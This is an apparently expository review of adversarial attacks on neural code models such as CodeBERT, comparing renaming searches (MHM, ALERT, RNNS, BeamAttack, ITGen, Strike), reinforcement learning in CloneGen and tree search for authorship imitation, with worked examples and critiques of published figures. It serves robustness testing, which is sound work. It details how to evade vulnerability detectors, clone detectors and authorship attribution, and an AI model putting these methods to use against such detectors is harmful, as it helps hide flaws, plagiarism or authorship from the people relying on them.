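*Towards Robustness of Deep Program Processing Models* tested MHM on functionality classification, clone detection and defect prediction. MHM reduced the models' scores by an average of 75.5%. Much of this reduction may not require Metropolis-Hastings sampling. A simpler search, limited to 100 steps, tried one random renaming at a time and kept it only if the probability of the correct label fell. This search reduced the scores of an LSTM by 60.0% and of ASTNN by 45.7%.

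A third search also accepted only improvements, but used gradients to choose the names. It did more damage than MHM on average, with a reduction of 87.2%, and needed fewer model calls. But on clone detection, MHM did far better than this search against ASTNN and another tree-based model. Judging from the logs, the gradient-guided search seems to have often got stuck at programs that no single renaming could improve, where accepting a worse program helps.

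In the 2025 benchmark by Wen and colleagues, which covers three newer models and four tasks, MHM had an average success rate of 38.0% when a language model proposed the names, the lowest of the guided searches. With random names it reached 45.6%, about the same as greedy search at 45.7%. It also found adversarial programs that the other searches missed, mostly in vulnerability detection, where adding MHM to beam search raised the success rate from 62.2% to 81.6%. The vulnerability detectors were right only about 63% of the time on unaltered code. If they were also unsure of their answers, MHM would have accepted nearly every renaming and reached programs that a stricter search would have missed.

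## Searching with greedy, beam and genetic methods

MHM picks both the variable and its new name at random, and uses the model's probabilities only to decide whether to keep the change. Later attacks also need score-based access and the correct label, but they choose their changes more carefully. Each must decide which new names to consider for a variable, which variable to change first, and how to explore combinations of changes.

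### Where the new names come from

*Natural Attack for Pre-trained Models of Code* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a C function, `buffer_empty`, with one parameter, `buffer`. MHM fooled the model by renaming the parameter to `qmp_async_cmd_handler`, a legal but bizarre name for a buffer. The paper's own attack, ALERT, fooled the same model by renaming it to `queue`.

ALERT gets its names by having CodeBERT or GraphCodeBERT fill in masked tokens. It works in four steps:

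1. Split the variable's name into pieces that the model's vocabulary contains. For example, `index2dict` becomes `index`, `2` and `dict`.
2. Use the model to find the likeliest replacements for each piece, given the surrounding code.
3. Join the new pieces into names, and measure how close the embedding of each name is to that of the original.
4. Keep the 30 closest of 60 names, and discard keywords and illegal names.

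ALERT does this for every place where the variable occurs and pools the results.

Other attacks take names from existing code. ACCENT, the attack in *Adversarial Robustness of Deep Code Comment Generation*, considers the five names in its collection whose embeddings are nearest to the original's. *A Black-Box Attack on Code Models via Representation Nearest Neighbor Search* (Zhang, Ma and colleagues, 2023) introduced RNNS, which uses a much larger pool of names from public code. RNNS excludes any name whose embedding is too far from the original's or whose length differs by four characters or more.

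Yang and colleagues asked four programmers to rate the new names in 100 short C functions from 1 (very unnatural) to 5 (very natural). ALERT's names averaged close to 4 and MHM's about 2 (the paper reports both 1.86 and 2.18 for MHM). When MHM chose from ALERT's names, its ratings were almost as good as ALERT's, so the improvement came from the names, not the search.

Natural names also make an attack harder, which explains why two studies rank MHM and ALERT differently. *An Extensive Study on Adversarial Attack against Pre-trained Models of Code* (Du, Wen and colleagues, 2023) compared five attacks on three small models, CodeBERT, CodeGPT and PLBART, across clone detection, vulnerability detection and summarisation. MHM had the highest average success rate, 57.8%, while ALERT's was 20.3%. In Yang and colleagues' experiments, ALERT beat MHM on every task. Du and colleagues let MHM use arbitrary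 names, whereas Yang and colleagues restricted it to the names ALERT could use. Comparing two search methods is therefore of little use unless both choose from the same names.

### Which variable to change first

ALERT ranks the variables by how much the model relies on their names. It masks one occurrence of a name at a time and records how far the probability p of the correct label falls. The importance of a variable v is the sum of these falls:

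importance(v) = Σ [ p(x) − p(x with occurrence i of v masked) ], over all occurrences i of v

A name that appears many times can therefore rank high even if each occurrence matters little.

RNNS ranks variables by how much renaming them can change the model's output probabilities. It replaces each variable with 16 short fixed names in turn and calculates the variance of each label's probability across the 16 results. It then averages these variances for each variable and ranks the variables from highest average to lowest.

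BeamAttack, which Du and colleagues designed after their comparison, ranks names by the kind of statement they occur in, so the ranking needs no queries. They based the order on an experiment that restricted MHM to names from one kind of statement at a time. When MHM could change up to three names, it fooled CodeBERT's clone detector in 26.1% of cases with names from `for` statements, but only 11.3% with names from `return` statements. For vulnerability detection, names from `if` statements worked best, at 21.1%.

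This difference arises partly because a `return` statement usually contains few names. When MHM could change only one name, the clone-detection figures were much closer, at 16.1% and 11.1%. For summarisation, changing up to three names in the function's header succeeded in 88.8% of cases, far more than in any kind of statement. But the header contains the function's name, so many of these changes may have succeeded by removing information.

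The order in which a search tries variables seems to affect the number of queries more than the success rate. Wen and colleagues ran beam search with five ways of ordering the variables. With one set of candidate names, the average success rate was 51.4% for a random order and 52.3% for a ranking made once at the start by masking. The best method, which recalculated the ranking after every change, reached 53.4%. Ranking once used 17% fewer queries than the random order, while recalculating used more than twice as many. The success rates are probably close because a search that continues until it has tried every variable will reach the important ones in any order.

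### Three searches on one function

This C function adds up the first `n` numbers in a list:

```
int f(int *a, int n) {
    int s = 0;
    while (n > 0) s += a[--n];
    return s;
}
```

Suppose a classifier chooses between "adds up a list" and "looks up a value", and gives the correct label a probability of 0.90. It makes a mistake when that probability falls below 0.50. Each variable has two candidate names: `top` and `key` for `s`, `map` and `row` for `a`, and `size` and `pos` for `n`. Including the original names, the program has 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 versions. The table gives invented probabilities for 18 of them, and the other nine are above 0.50.

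| Name for `s` | `a`, `n` | `map`, `n` | `row`, `n` | `a`, `size` | `map`, `size` | `map`, `pos` |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| `s` | 0.90 | 0.84 | 0.87 | 0.80 | 0.72 | 0.79 |
| `top` | 0.70 | 0.66 | 0.68 | 0.63 | 0.58 | 0.63 |
| `key` | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.73 | 0.68 | **0.40** | 0.57 |

Only the version with `key`, `map` and `size` fools the model. On its own, `key` has less effect on the model than `top`, but together with `map` it suggests a lookup table.

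**Greedy search** takes the variables in order of importance, here `s`, `a`, `n`. For each one it tries every candidate and keeps the name that lowers the probability most:

1. For `s`, it tries `top` (0.70) and `key` (0.75), and keeps `top`.
2. For `a`, it tries `map` (0.66) and `row` (0.68), and keeps `map`.
3. For `n`, it tries `size` (0.58) and `pos` (0.63), and keeps `size`.

After six queries, the search has no variables left to rename, and the probability is still 0.58. The mistake was choosing `top` in the first step, and the search can't undo it because it never returns to a variable it has already renamed.

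**Beam search** keeps several partial solutions at once. The number it keeps is the beam width, which is 2 here:

1. It tries both names for `s` and keeps both versions.
2. It tries both names for `a` in each version. The four results are 0.66 and 0.68 with `top`, and 0.60 and 0.73 with `key`. It keeps the best two, `key` with `map` (0.60) and `top` with `map` (0.66).
3. It tries `size` in the better version, and the probability falls to 0.40.

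This takes seven queries, only one more than greedy search. If step 3 had failed, the search would have tried three more versions. With a beam width of 1, it would be the same as greedy search. A wider beam finds more combinations but takes more queries, and it can still discard a version that would have become the best later.

**A genetic algorithm** treats each version of the program as an individual in a population. An individual's chromosome lists the name given to each variable, and each entry is a gene. Fitness measures how far the version has lowered the probability, so a version that lowers it from 0.90 to 0.70 has a fitness of 0.20.

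ALERT starts its genetic algorithm only if greedy search has failed. It takes the names that greedy search chose and puts each in a separate chromosome:

| Chromosome (`s`, `a`, `n`) | How it arose | Fitness |
|---|---|---|
| `top`, `a`, `n` | Start | 0.20 |
| `s`, `map`, `n` | Start | 0.06 |
| `s`, `a`, `size` | Start | 0.10 |
| `s`, `map`, `size` | Crossover | 0.18 |
| `key`, `a`, `n` | Mutation | 0.15 |

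Crossover joins the first part of one chromosome to the last part of another. Here it takes `s` and `map` from the second chromosome and `size` from the third. Mutation replaces one gene at random, and in this case it replaces `top` with `key`. The algorithm then keeps the three fittest chromosomes and drops the two with fitness 0.06 and 0.10.

In the next round, crossover can take `key` from the mutated chromosome and `map` and `size` from the other new one. The result has a probability of 0.40 and fools the model. This run was lucky, since another might have mutated a different gene or cut the chromosomes elsewhere. ALERT therefore creates 64 new chromosomes per round, on average 70% by crossover and the rest by mutation. It runs for ten rounds or five rounds per variable, whichever is more, but stops early if it succeeds.

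### What the extra searching bought

Yang and colleagues compared greedy search alone with the full version of ALERT, and with MHM using ALERT's names. The success rates below are averages over vulnerability detection, clone detection and authorship attribution.

| Target model | MHM | ALERT, greedy search only | ALERT in full |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeBERT | 25.0% | 34.3% | 39.1% |
| GraphCodeBERT | 30.2% | 42.2% | 48.8% |

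Greedy search used 83% fewer queries than MHM, and the full attack used 50% fewer. The genetic stage added 5 to 7 percentage points to the success rate but nearly tripled the number of queries. The largest gain was for authorship attribution on GraphCodeBERT, where success rose from 46.8% to 61.5%.

BeamAttack proposes names the same way as ALERT but searches differently. It groups the names by kind of statement and searches one group at a time, starting with the most promising. Within a group, it can rename the variables in any order. The beam width is 2 for clone detection, 3 for vulnerability detection and 5 for summarisation. Because earlier choices may no longer be the best, the attack finishes with another pass over the names it has replaced. In the invented function, such a pass would have let greedy search succeed by changing `top` to `key`.

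Du and colleagues compared BeamAttack with ALERT in 18 settings, and BeamAttack had the higher success rate in all of them. On average, its success rate was about a fifth higher than ALERT's in relative terms, and it used 12% fewer queries. Later experiments by other teams did not reproduce this advantage. When Duan and colleagues ran the two attacks on two tasks, ALERT beat BeamAttack on both.

### Learning from earlier attempts

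A greedy search that has tried 30 names for a variable keeps the best one and discards the results for the other 29. RNNS and ITGen instead use earlier results to decide what to try next.

RNNS treats the search for a name as movement through the space of embeddings. Suppose the search has just replaced one name with a better one. The difference between their embeddings gives a direction, and RNNS assumes that names further along in that direction may be better still. Let E be the embedding of a name, and α a number between 0 and 1 that controls how much the latest step counts:

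step = (1 − α) × previous step + α × ( E(current name) − E(previous name) )

target = E(current name) + step

For example, if the original name lies at (0, 0) and the first improvement at (2, 1), with α = 0.5 and no earlier step, the new step is (1, 0.5) and the target is (3, 1.5). RNNS finds the 60 permitted names nearest the target and tests each on the model. Finding the names requires no queries, so the pool can be very large, but testing each name requires one.

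A direction that helped once may not help again, but RNNS still had a higher success rate than both MHM and ALERT on all 18 fine-tuned models that Zhang and colleagues tested. It used the fewest queries on eight of them.

*Iterative Generation of Adversarial Example for Deep Code Models* (2025) presents ITGen, which learns about whole combinations of names. It represents each version of a program as a string of bits. For the function above, six bits would be enough, one for each candidate name, with a 1 for each name the version uses. ITGen then applies Bayesian optimisation, a method for finding the best setting of something that is expensive to test:

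1. Fit a cheap statistical model to the versions tried so far. It predicts the score of each untried version and how uncertain that prediction is.
2. Choose the versions that look most promising, and query the target model with them.
3. Add the results to the data and repeat.

The uncertainty matters because the best combination may not look promising at first. After greedy search failed on the invented function, `map` had lowered the probability by 0.04 and `size` by 0.08. Subtracting both from the 0.75 for `key` gives a prediction of 0.63 for the version that fools the model. This is worse than the 0.58 already found, so a search that relied only on the prediction would never try that version. Bayesian optimisation can also choose a version because its score is uncertain, which can reveal that `key` and `map` work much better together.

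ITGen also learns how much weight to give each bit, and it chooses versions that differ from one another to avoid using several queries on near-copies. *Iterative Generation of Adversarial Example for Deep Code Models* reports that, on nine models, ITGen's average success rate was 48% higher than ALERT's and 70% higher than BeamAttack's. These are relative gains, so a rise from 20% to about 30% would be a 48% gain.

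### Changing the structure as well

The attacks above only rename identifiers, but CODA also changes loops and other structures. It narrows the search by borrowing its edits from similar programs that have a different label. Tian and colleagues tested it on 15 models and found that it revealed 73% more faults than ALERT on average.

Strike first rewrites code with a language model, then renames identifiers. The rewrites start with dead code, then move to loops and branches, and finally reorder statements. One request to the language model produces ten rewrites of a block, and Strike keeps up to five. It tests three versions of the program at a time and builds on the best. If two batches in a row bring no improvement, it tests fewer versions at a time, and eventually moves on to the next kind of edit. The search stops as soon as a version fools the model being tested.

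For the renaming stage, Strike samples 256 programs from a public collection and takes the names from the 32 programs least similar to the one under attack. For each identifier, it then considers the 30 of these names most similar to the original. The collection is the part of each benchmark not used for testing, so it includes the target model's training data, as CODA's does.

In each round, Strike's greedy search tries every candidate for every identifier it has not yet renamed and makes the best change, so it does not follow a fixed order of variables. It accepts this change even if the score gets worse, and stops after two such changes in a row. This can get the search past a point where no single change improves the score, but a program with ten identifiers needs up to 300 queries in the first round alone.

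Duan and colleagues compared Strike with four earlier attacks on CodeBERT, CodeGPT and CodeT5. These are the average success rates:

| Attack | Clone detection | Summarisation |
|---|---|---|
| Strike | 35.5% | 73.5% |
| CODA | 24.6% | Needs labels |
| ITGen | 20.7% | No public code for this task |
| ALERT | 17.9% | 48.4% |
| BeamAttack | 14.2% | 37.3% |

Strike also fooled the vulnerability detectors almost every time. On clone detection, ITGen and CODA needed fewer queries than Strike, while ALERT and BeamAttack needed more. Against CodeBERT's clone detector, Strike used an average of 906 queries per program. This excludes its requests to the language model, about four to five per program.

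Duan and colleagues attribute Strike's lead mainly to its wider range of edits, but their own results suggest that its renaming contributed nearly as much. Strike's average success rate across the three tasks and three models falls from 69% to 55% without the structural edits. ALERT, which also only renames, averages 42%. About 12 points of Strike's lead over ALERT therefore come from better renaming and about 14 from the structural edits. Strike's success rate falls further, to 32%, without renaming, so these models were still most vulnerable to changes in names.

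### Seven searches with the same names

RNNS, BeamAttack, ITGen and Strike each performed best in a comparison run by its own designers, and each differs from its rivals in several ways at once. Wen and colleagues, two of whom had also worked on RNNS, isolated the effect of the search method by having seven searches choose from the same candidate names, which a masked language model proposed as in ALERT. They ran the searches on CodeBERT, GraphCodeBERT and CodeT5 for authorship attribution, clone detection, functionality classification and vulnerability detection.

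| Search | Average success rate | Queries, relative to greedy search |
|---|---|---|
| Genetic algorithm | 49.3% | 6.2 |
| PWVS (greedy, with effects recalculated after each change) | 46.1% | 1.3 |
| Beam search, width 2 | 46.1% | 1.8 |
| CodeAttack (greedy, with limits on how much may change) | 46.0% | 5.4 |
| RNNS | 45.8% | 1.1 |
| Greedy search | 45.1% | 1 |
| MHM | 38.0% | 7.1 |

The table gives ratios because the published query counts are hard to interpret. Wen and colleagues report that greedy search used an average of 24,916 queries to generate successful adversarial code. This can hardly be an average per program, because a program with ten variables and 30 candidate names for each needs only about 300 queries, plus a few for the ranking. Even for ALERT, which adds a genetic algorithm, Du and colleagues report averages of about 2,000 queries per program. The ratios are still informative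 if Wen and colleagues counted queries the same way for every search.

The first six searches are within about four points of one another, so the choice between them matters less than it appears from the separate papers. RNNS did hardly better than plain greedy search. But Wen and colleagues describe their version of RNNS as greedy search with RNNS's way of ranking variables, and it had to use the shared names. The benchmark is therefore weak evidence about RNNS's larger pool and its method of predicting good names, which may be the source of its advantage.

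The genetic algorithm's lead comes entirely from one model. On GraphCodeBERT it averaged 52.9%, compared with 40.4% for greedy search, but on CodeBERT and CodeT5 the two averages were within 0.1 points. On CodeBERT's vulnerability detector it did much worse than greedy search, with 41.1% compared with 54.6%. The authorship figures are uncertain because the test set has only 132 programs, some of which the models misclassified before any attack.

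Wen and colleagues also tested a random search, which succeeded in 26.2% of cases. The table above omits it because it used random strings as names. Greedy search with the same kind of names succeeded in 45.7% of cases, so guidance from the model's scores added almost 20 percentage points, far more than any refinement of greedy search did.

### Success against naturalness

The benchmark compared three kinds of names. A masked language model proposed the token-based names in the table above, which are close to the original name. Code-based names come from the same model, but Wen and colleagues chose them by how little they changed the embedding of the whole program. Random names are random strings of characters. For a variable called `pic`, the three methods produced `pc`, `pics` and `IXSfZ`.

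Three experienced developers judged whether the names in a sample of adversarial programs looked unnatural. The last column gives the range of their scores, counting "difficult to judge" as half.

| Names | Greedy search | Genetic algorithm | Judged unnatural |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token-based | 45.1% | 49.3% | 6–10% |
| Code-based | 51.0% | 53.5% | 21–35% |
| Random | 45.7% | 53.2% | 97–100% |

Code-based names were more successful than token-based ones but less natural. Their success may be partly due to the searches having 90 code-based names to choose from for each variable and only 30 token-based ones. The sample for the human judgements was small and came only from authorship attribution.

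Random names gained little on average and were obvious to the reviewers. On functionality classification, greedy search succeeded in 59.0% of cases with random names and 52.2% with token-based names. On clone detection, random names succeeded in only 3.7% of cases, compared with 15.2% for token-based names. A tester who used only random names would wrongly conclude that these clone detectors were very robust to renaming.

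Wen and colleagues then paired the searches. With code-based names, the best pair, RNNS and the genetic algorithm, succeeded in 61.4% of cases, while ALERT, which pairs greedy search with the genetic algorithm, succeeded in 53.4%. The new pairs run two searches independently and count a success by either one, whereas ALERT's genetic algorithm starts from the names that greedy search found. With token-based names, ALERT succeeded in 47.8% of cases, slightly less than the genetic algorithm alone, so starting from a failed greedy search may limit what the second search can find. Running the searches independently avoids this but requires the queries of both.

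### Choosing a search

Greedy search makes sense when the query budget is tight. The tester should rank the variables once, by masking, and limit the number of names tried for each. In Du and colleagues' comparison, two greedy attacks, ACCENT and WIR-Random, averaged 160 and 213 queries per program and succeeded in 36% and 39% of cases. That is about two-thirds of MHM's success rate, with roughly an eighth of its queries or fewer. Beam search with a width of 2 is worth trying on programs where greedy search fails. ITGen is also designed for small query budgets, but Duan and colleagues found public code for it only for clone detection.

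If the adversarial programs must look natural, the choice of names matters more than the choice of search method. Token-based names are the safest of the three kinds in the benchmark, and a tester can combine them with any of the searches. The success rate will probably be lower than with a freer choice of names, and it should not be compared with rates for attacks that use arbitrary names. A few people should check a sample, because a name close to the original can still be a poor one, such as `pc` for a picture originally named `pic`.

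If neither restriction applies, the tester can run two or more different searches with code-based and random names, and add structural edits such as Strike's. Each search finds some adversarial programs that the others miss. The report should give the total number of queries across all searches, including those that failed.

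## Ordering transformations with reinforcement learning and tree search

A greedy search works well when each useful edit lowers the probability of the correct label by itself, but structural edits often don't. In an example from Quiring and colleagues, turning a `for` loop into a `while` loop and replacing the C++ output operator with `printf` together make the model attribute author A's code to author B. A single edit may not change a model's scores, and hill climbing, which looks only one edit ahead, then has no basis for choosing an edit.

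One of the attacked models is a random forest, a collection of decision trees that vote on who wrote a program. A tree might test whether the program has more than one `while` loop. If the program has none, rewriting one `for` loop as a `while` loop would leave that tree's vote unchanged, but rewriting two could change it.

Order matters too, because one edit can create the place where another applies. CloneGen can turn `for` loops into `while` loops and `while` loops into `for` loops, but doing one after the other does not restore the original:

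```
for (i = 0; i < 10; i++) { sum += i; }
i = 0; while (i < 10) { sum += i; i++; }
i = 0; for (; i < 10;) { sum += i; i++; }
```

CloneGen can reach the third version only through the second. An attacker cannot try every sequence, because the 36 transformations that Quiring and colleagues use give about 60 million five-edit sequences.

### The attack as a decision process

Reinforcement learning is a family of methods for learning by trial and error which actions lead to a reward. To use it, a tester describes the attack as a Markov decision process, which has these parts:

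- The state, s, is the current program.
- An action, a, is a transformation.
- The reward, r, is a number computed from the target model's response to the new program.
- The policy, π(a|s), gives the probability of choosing each action in each state.

"Markov" means that the state contains everything about the past that affects what happens next. An episode starts with the original program and ends when the model makes a mistake or the attack reaches its limit of edits. The aim is to find the policy with the highest expected return, which is the sum of the rewards with later ones counting for less:

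return = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

The discount γ is a number between 0 and 1. A lower value favours shorter sequences.

With score-based access, an obvious reward is the fall in the probability of the correct label. If pₜ is that probability after t edits, the reward for edit t is pₜ₋₁ − pₜ. Without discounting, the intermediate values cancel and the return for T edits is p₀ − p_T. A sequence whose first three edits leave the probability unchanged therefore has the same return as one that lowers it steadily, provided both end at the same probability. A greedy search chooses each edit by its immediate reward, so it would have no basis for starting the first sequence.

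### Q-learning

Q-learning estimates a value Q(s, a) for each action in each state. This is the return the attacker can expect after taking action a in state s and choosing the best actions from then on. After each edit, the method adjusts its estimate:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

Here s′ is the new program, the maximum is over all actions a′ available in s′, and α is the learning rate, which controls the size of the adjustment. The bracket is the difference between the new evidence and the old estimate.

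Suppose a model assigns the correct author a probability of 0.90. Rewriting the loop leaves this unchanged. Replacing the output call then lowers it to 0.30, which changes the model's answer and ends the episode. Let all estimates start at 0, with α = 0.5 and γ = 0.9.

In the first episode, the loop edit earns no reward, so its value stays at 0. The output edit earns 0.60, and its value rises to 0.5 × 0.60 = 0.30. In the second episode, the loop edit again earns nothing, but it leads to a program where the output edit now has a value of 0.30, so the loop edit's value rises to 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.30 = 0.135. If the attacker keeps repeating the sequence, the value of the loop edit approaches 0.9 × 0.60 = 0.54, so the method learns that the edit is worth making even though it earns no immediate reward.

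To find such a sequence, the learner must sometimes take actions that look worthless, so it usually picks a small share of its actions at random.

Tian, Wang and colleagues (2021) applied Q-learning to this problem in *Generating Adversarial Examples of Source Code Classification Models*. According to Asgari and colleagues, the method treats generating adversarial programs as a Markov decision process and rewards drops in the model's confidence, much as in the example above.

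A table of Q values would be little use on a large collection of programs. Two programs hardly ever pass through exactly the same state, so values learned on one would not help with the next. Practical systems therefore use a neural network, which can give similar estimates for similar programs.

### Learning the policy directly

Policy-gradient methods skip the table of values and train a network to choose actions. Let θ stand for the network's parameters and τ for a complete episode, with its states and actions. If R(τ) is the total reward of the episode, the gradient of the expected reward is

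∇R̄ = E[ R(τ) ∇ log p_θ(τ) ]

where p_θ(τ) is the probability that the policy produces the episode. In practice, the attacker runs a number of episodes and then changes the parameters to make the actions from well-rewarded episodes more likely.

Calculating this gradient requires no access to the target model's internals. The probability of an episode is the product of the probabilities of the policy's choices and the probabilities of their results given those choices, and only the former depend on θ. The target model affects the calculation only through R(τ), which the attacker computes from the model's outputs.

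The basic method is wasteful because every change to the policy makes the earlier episodes out of date. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which OpenAI researchers published in 2017, reuses episodes by correcting for the difference between the old and new policies. Its usual form maximises the average of

min( ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) A )

Here ρ is the new probability of an action divided by its old probability. A, the advantage, measures how much better the action turned out than expected. The clip function keeps ρ between 1 − ε and 1 + ε, where ε is often 0.2. If the old policy chose a successful action 20% of the time, raising that probability above 24% does not increase the objective until new episodes are collected. The limit prevents a few lucky episodes from changing the policy too much.

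### CloneGen's reward

Zhang and colleagues used PPO in CloneGen to choose among its fifteen operators, one at a time. The reward comes from TextLSTM, a clone detector that reads programs as text. After each edit, TextLSTM compares the new version with the original program:

- If it no longer recognises the two as clones, the reward is 10 and the episode ends.
- If it still recognises them, the reward is −0.5 × similarity.

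Similarity compares the new version with the previous one. It is 1 minus the ratio of the edit distance (the number of characters to insert, delete or replace) to the length of the longer version. An edit that changes nothing has a similarity of 1 and gets the full penalty of 0.5. One sentence in the paper gives such an edit a similarity of 0, but that contradicts the formula and would leave useless edits unpenalized.

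The learner receives an extra penalty for inserting junk code, because it could otherwise insert any amount. The penalty for each insertion is 0.5 times the number of earlier insertions in the same episode. If the count starts at zero, the penalties for the first three insertions are 0, 0.5 and 1.

Here is an invented episode:

| Step | Edit | Similarity | TextLSTM's answer | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
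| 1 | Rename a variable | 0.96 | Clone | −0.48 |
| 2 | Change `while` loops, though there are none | 1.00 | Clone | −0.50 |
| 3 | Add junk code | 0.80 | Clone | −0.40 |
| 4 | Rewrite constants | 0.90 | Clone | −0.45 |
| 5 | Add junk code | 0.84 | Not a clone | 10 − 0.50 = 9.50 |

The total is 7.67. A simple policy-gradient update would make all five edits more likely, including the useless one in step 2. But episodes without that step earn 0.50 more, so over many episodes the policy should learn to leave it out.

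The small penalties give the learner some information before its first success. If the only reward were 10 for escaping detection, an unsuccessful episode would provide no information about which edits were better. The junk penalty also grows quickly, reaching 10.5 after seven insertions, which is more than the reward for success, while nothing comparable limits the rewriting of constants.

The reward also doesn't depend on whether the program still behaves the same. Some of CloneGen's operators, such as the `do` loop and `switch` rules, can break a program. If a broken program is more likely to escape detection, the learner will come to choose the edit that broke it more often. The risk of breaking a program grows with the number of edits. If each edit had a 2% chance of changing the behaviour, five edits would do so about 10% of the time, and twenty about 33%. A safer design would check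 each program before querying the detector and end the episode without a reward if the program fails.

The reward can be computed from TextLSTM's yes-or-no answer alone. For the state, Zhang and colleagues turn the current program into a vector with a network that they describe as the same as the clone detector's. If this is TextLSTM's own encoder, the learner receives information from inside the model, so the attack on TextLSTM is not strictly black-box. The state leaves out the original program, although the detector compares every new version with it.

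### What the learner achieved

Zhang and colleagues applied the learner and three other searches to 52,000 C and C++ programs. The table gives the time each search took and the F1 scores of three clone detectors on the transformed programs. A lower F1 score means a more damaging attack.

| Search | TextLSTM | ASTNN | TBCCD | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random search | 0.882 | 0.701 | 0.891 | 0.88 |
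| Genetic algorithm | 0.666 | 0.592 | 0.739 | 4.33 |
| Monte Carlo sampling | 0.877 | 0.676 | 0.908 | 20.70 |
| Reinforcement learning | 0.502 | 0.530 | 0.863 | 168 |

The learner lowered the scores of TextLSTM and ASTNN the most, but the genetic algorithm lowered TBCCD's score more than the learner did, in about a fortieth of the time. Even without a search, applying the operators for junk code, constants and deletions everywhere lowered TBCCD's score to 0.860, slightly below the learner's result.

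The paper's summary reports that TextLSTM missed 44.2% of the learner's clone pairs, ASTNN missed 40.1% and TBCCD missed 32.9%. In the detailed results, however, the TBCCD figure comes from the genetic algorithm. TBCCD missed only 12.9% of the learner's clone pairs, compared with 14.5% of random search's. Its F1 score is lower on the learner's programs than on random search's only because it raised more false alarms on them.

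The other two percentages are probably too low. Each is 1 minus the detector's recall (the share of true clones it finds), but the published precision, recall and F1 scores for TextLSTM and ASTNN do not fit the F1 formula. For the learner's attack on TextLSTM, a precision of 0.607 and a recall of 0.558 should give an F1 score of 0.58, but the paper reports 0.502.

The numbers do fit if each is an average over clone pairs and unrelated pairs, which were equally common in the test. TextLSTM would then have classified about 22% of one kind of pair correctly and 90% of the other, and ASTNN about 22% and 98%. These shares don't show which kind was harder, but it was far more likely the clones, because rewriting one program of a pair makes the two look less alike. If so, each detector missed about 78% of the learner's clone pairs. The same calculation for the genetic algorithm suggests that TextLSTM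 missed about 52% of its clone pairs and ASTNN about 70%.

### Was it a fair comparison?

The reinforcement learner was the only one of CloneGen's four searches that used a detector's output. Asgari and colleagues write that none of the four uses feedback from a model, but this is true only of the other three. Random search made each possible edit with a probability of one half. The remaining two had goals other than fooling a detector. The genetic algorithm looked for the program whose text differed most from the original, and Monte Carlo sampling looked for high perplexity, meaning code that a simple statistical model of program text predicts poorly.

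The experiment therefore doesn't show whether the learner's advantage came from reinforcement learning or from the feedback. To find out, a tester could give the genetic algorithm TextLSTM's answers and the same number of queries. A simpler test would use random search, which could produce about 190 versions of every program in 168 hours, not counting the time needed to query the detector. The tester could then keep any version that fooled TextLSTM.

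The comparison is fairer for ASTNN and TBCCD, because none of the searches received these models' outputs. The learner's success on them comes from transfer, which means that adversarial programs found on one model also fool another. Transfer worked well on ASTNN and poorly on TBCCD. TBCCD may have been harder to fool with edits chosen for a text-based detector because it uses both tokens and the syntax tree. However, the genetic algorithm also relied only on text and did much better on TBCCD.

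Zhang and colleagues also tested four older clone detectors, which compare programs using fixed rules rather than a trained model. On average, these detected 6.1% of the clones from random search and 4.9% of those from the learner. A tester therefore gains almost nothing from the extra 167 hours when the tools are this easy to evade.

### Tree search without a trained policy

Quiring and colleagues use Monte Carlo tree search to plan a separate sequence of edits for each program. The method is best known from AlphaGo, which beat the best human players at Go and used trained neural networks to guide its search. Quiring and colleagues use no trained policy, so their attack needs no training beforehand, but it also cannot use what it learns from one program on the next.

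The root of the tree is the current program, each branch is a transformation, and each node is the program that results. The search repeats these four steps:

1. Selection: start at the root and move down the tree to a node worth exploring. The rule for choosing a branch alternates between the highest average score, the fewest visits and the most variable scores.
2. Simulation: from that node, generate several random sequences of up to five transformations. Query the model with the program at the end of each sequence.
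3. Expansion: add the sequences to the tree. Sequences that begin with the same transformation share a node.
4. Backpropagation: pass each score back up the tree. Every node on the way records the score and adds one to its number of visits.

The three selection rules prevent the search from settling too early on one branch. A branch with few visits may be better than it looks, and one whose scores vary widely may contain a good sequence among poor ones.

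Suppose an attacker wants the model to name a particular programmer, to whom it currently gives a probability of 0.05. The first simulation produces three sequences, with invented scores:

| Sequence | Probability of the chosen programmer |
|---|---|
| Rewrite the loop, then replace the output call | 0.40 |
| Rewrite the loop, then add a type name | 0.10 |
| Rename a variable | 0.08 |

The loop edit now has two visits and an average of 0.25, while renaming has one visit and an average of 0.08. If the search stopped here, it would choose the loop edit as its first move. If the loop edit by itself left the probability at 0.05, a greedy search would have chosen renaming. The tree search can still choose the loop edit because the edit's average includes the results of later transformations.

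After a set number of rounds, the search commits to the best first move and builds on the tree from there. It stops when the attack succeeds, when it reaches its limit of moves, or when several rounds bring no improvement. Short sequences of moves are enough because a classifier can score any program, whereas in a board game the search usually has to play to the end to learn who won.

### Hiding and imitating programmers

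Quiring and colleagues tested the attack on 1,632 C++ programs by 204 people who had solved the same eight problems in a 2017 programming contest. They trained the models on seven problems and tested them on the eighth, repeating this for each problem. This made the models learn style, because all the programmers had solved the same problems.

They attacked their own versions of two published attribution methods. One is a random forest that uses words from the code and features of the syntax tree, and the other is an LSTM that uses only words.

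| Model | Accuracy before the attack | Hiding the author | Imitating, with sample files | Imitating, without samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 90.4% | 99.2% | 77.3% | 71.2% |
| LSTM | 88.4% | 99.1% | 81.3% | 69.1% |

Hiding a program's author usually required changing fewer than five lines. For imitation, Quiring and colleagues chose 20 programmers at random and tried to make each one's programs look like the work of each of the other 19. These attacks required more editing, mostly up to ten lines.

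In some of the imitation tests, the attacker had two other files by the programmer being imitated and could copy variable names, type names and included libraries from them. Such edits made up 48% of those used against the LSTM and 38% of those used against the random forest. The LSTM was easier to fool than the random forest when the attacker had these files, but harder when the attacker had to guess the names and libraries. This fits the LSTM's reliance on words, which are hard to guess without examples to copy.

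One successful imitation took four kinds of edit. The search added a type name, turned a `for` loop into a `while` loop, moved a declaration out of a loop header, and replaced C++ output with `printf`. The imitated programmer was one of the two hardest to imitate against the random forest. The attacker never saw this programmer's solution to the same problem.

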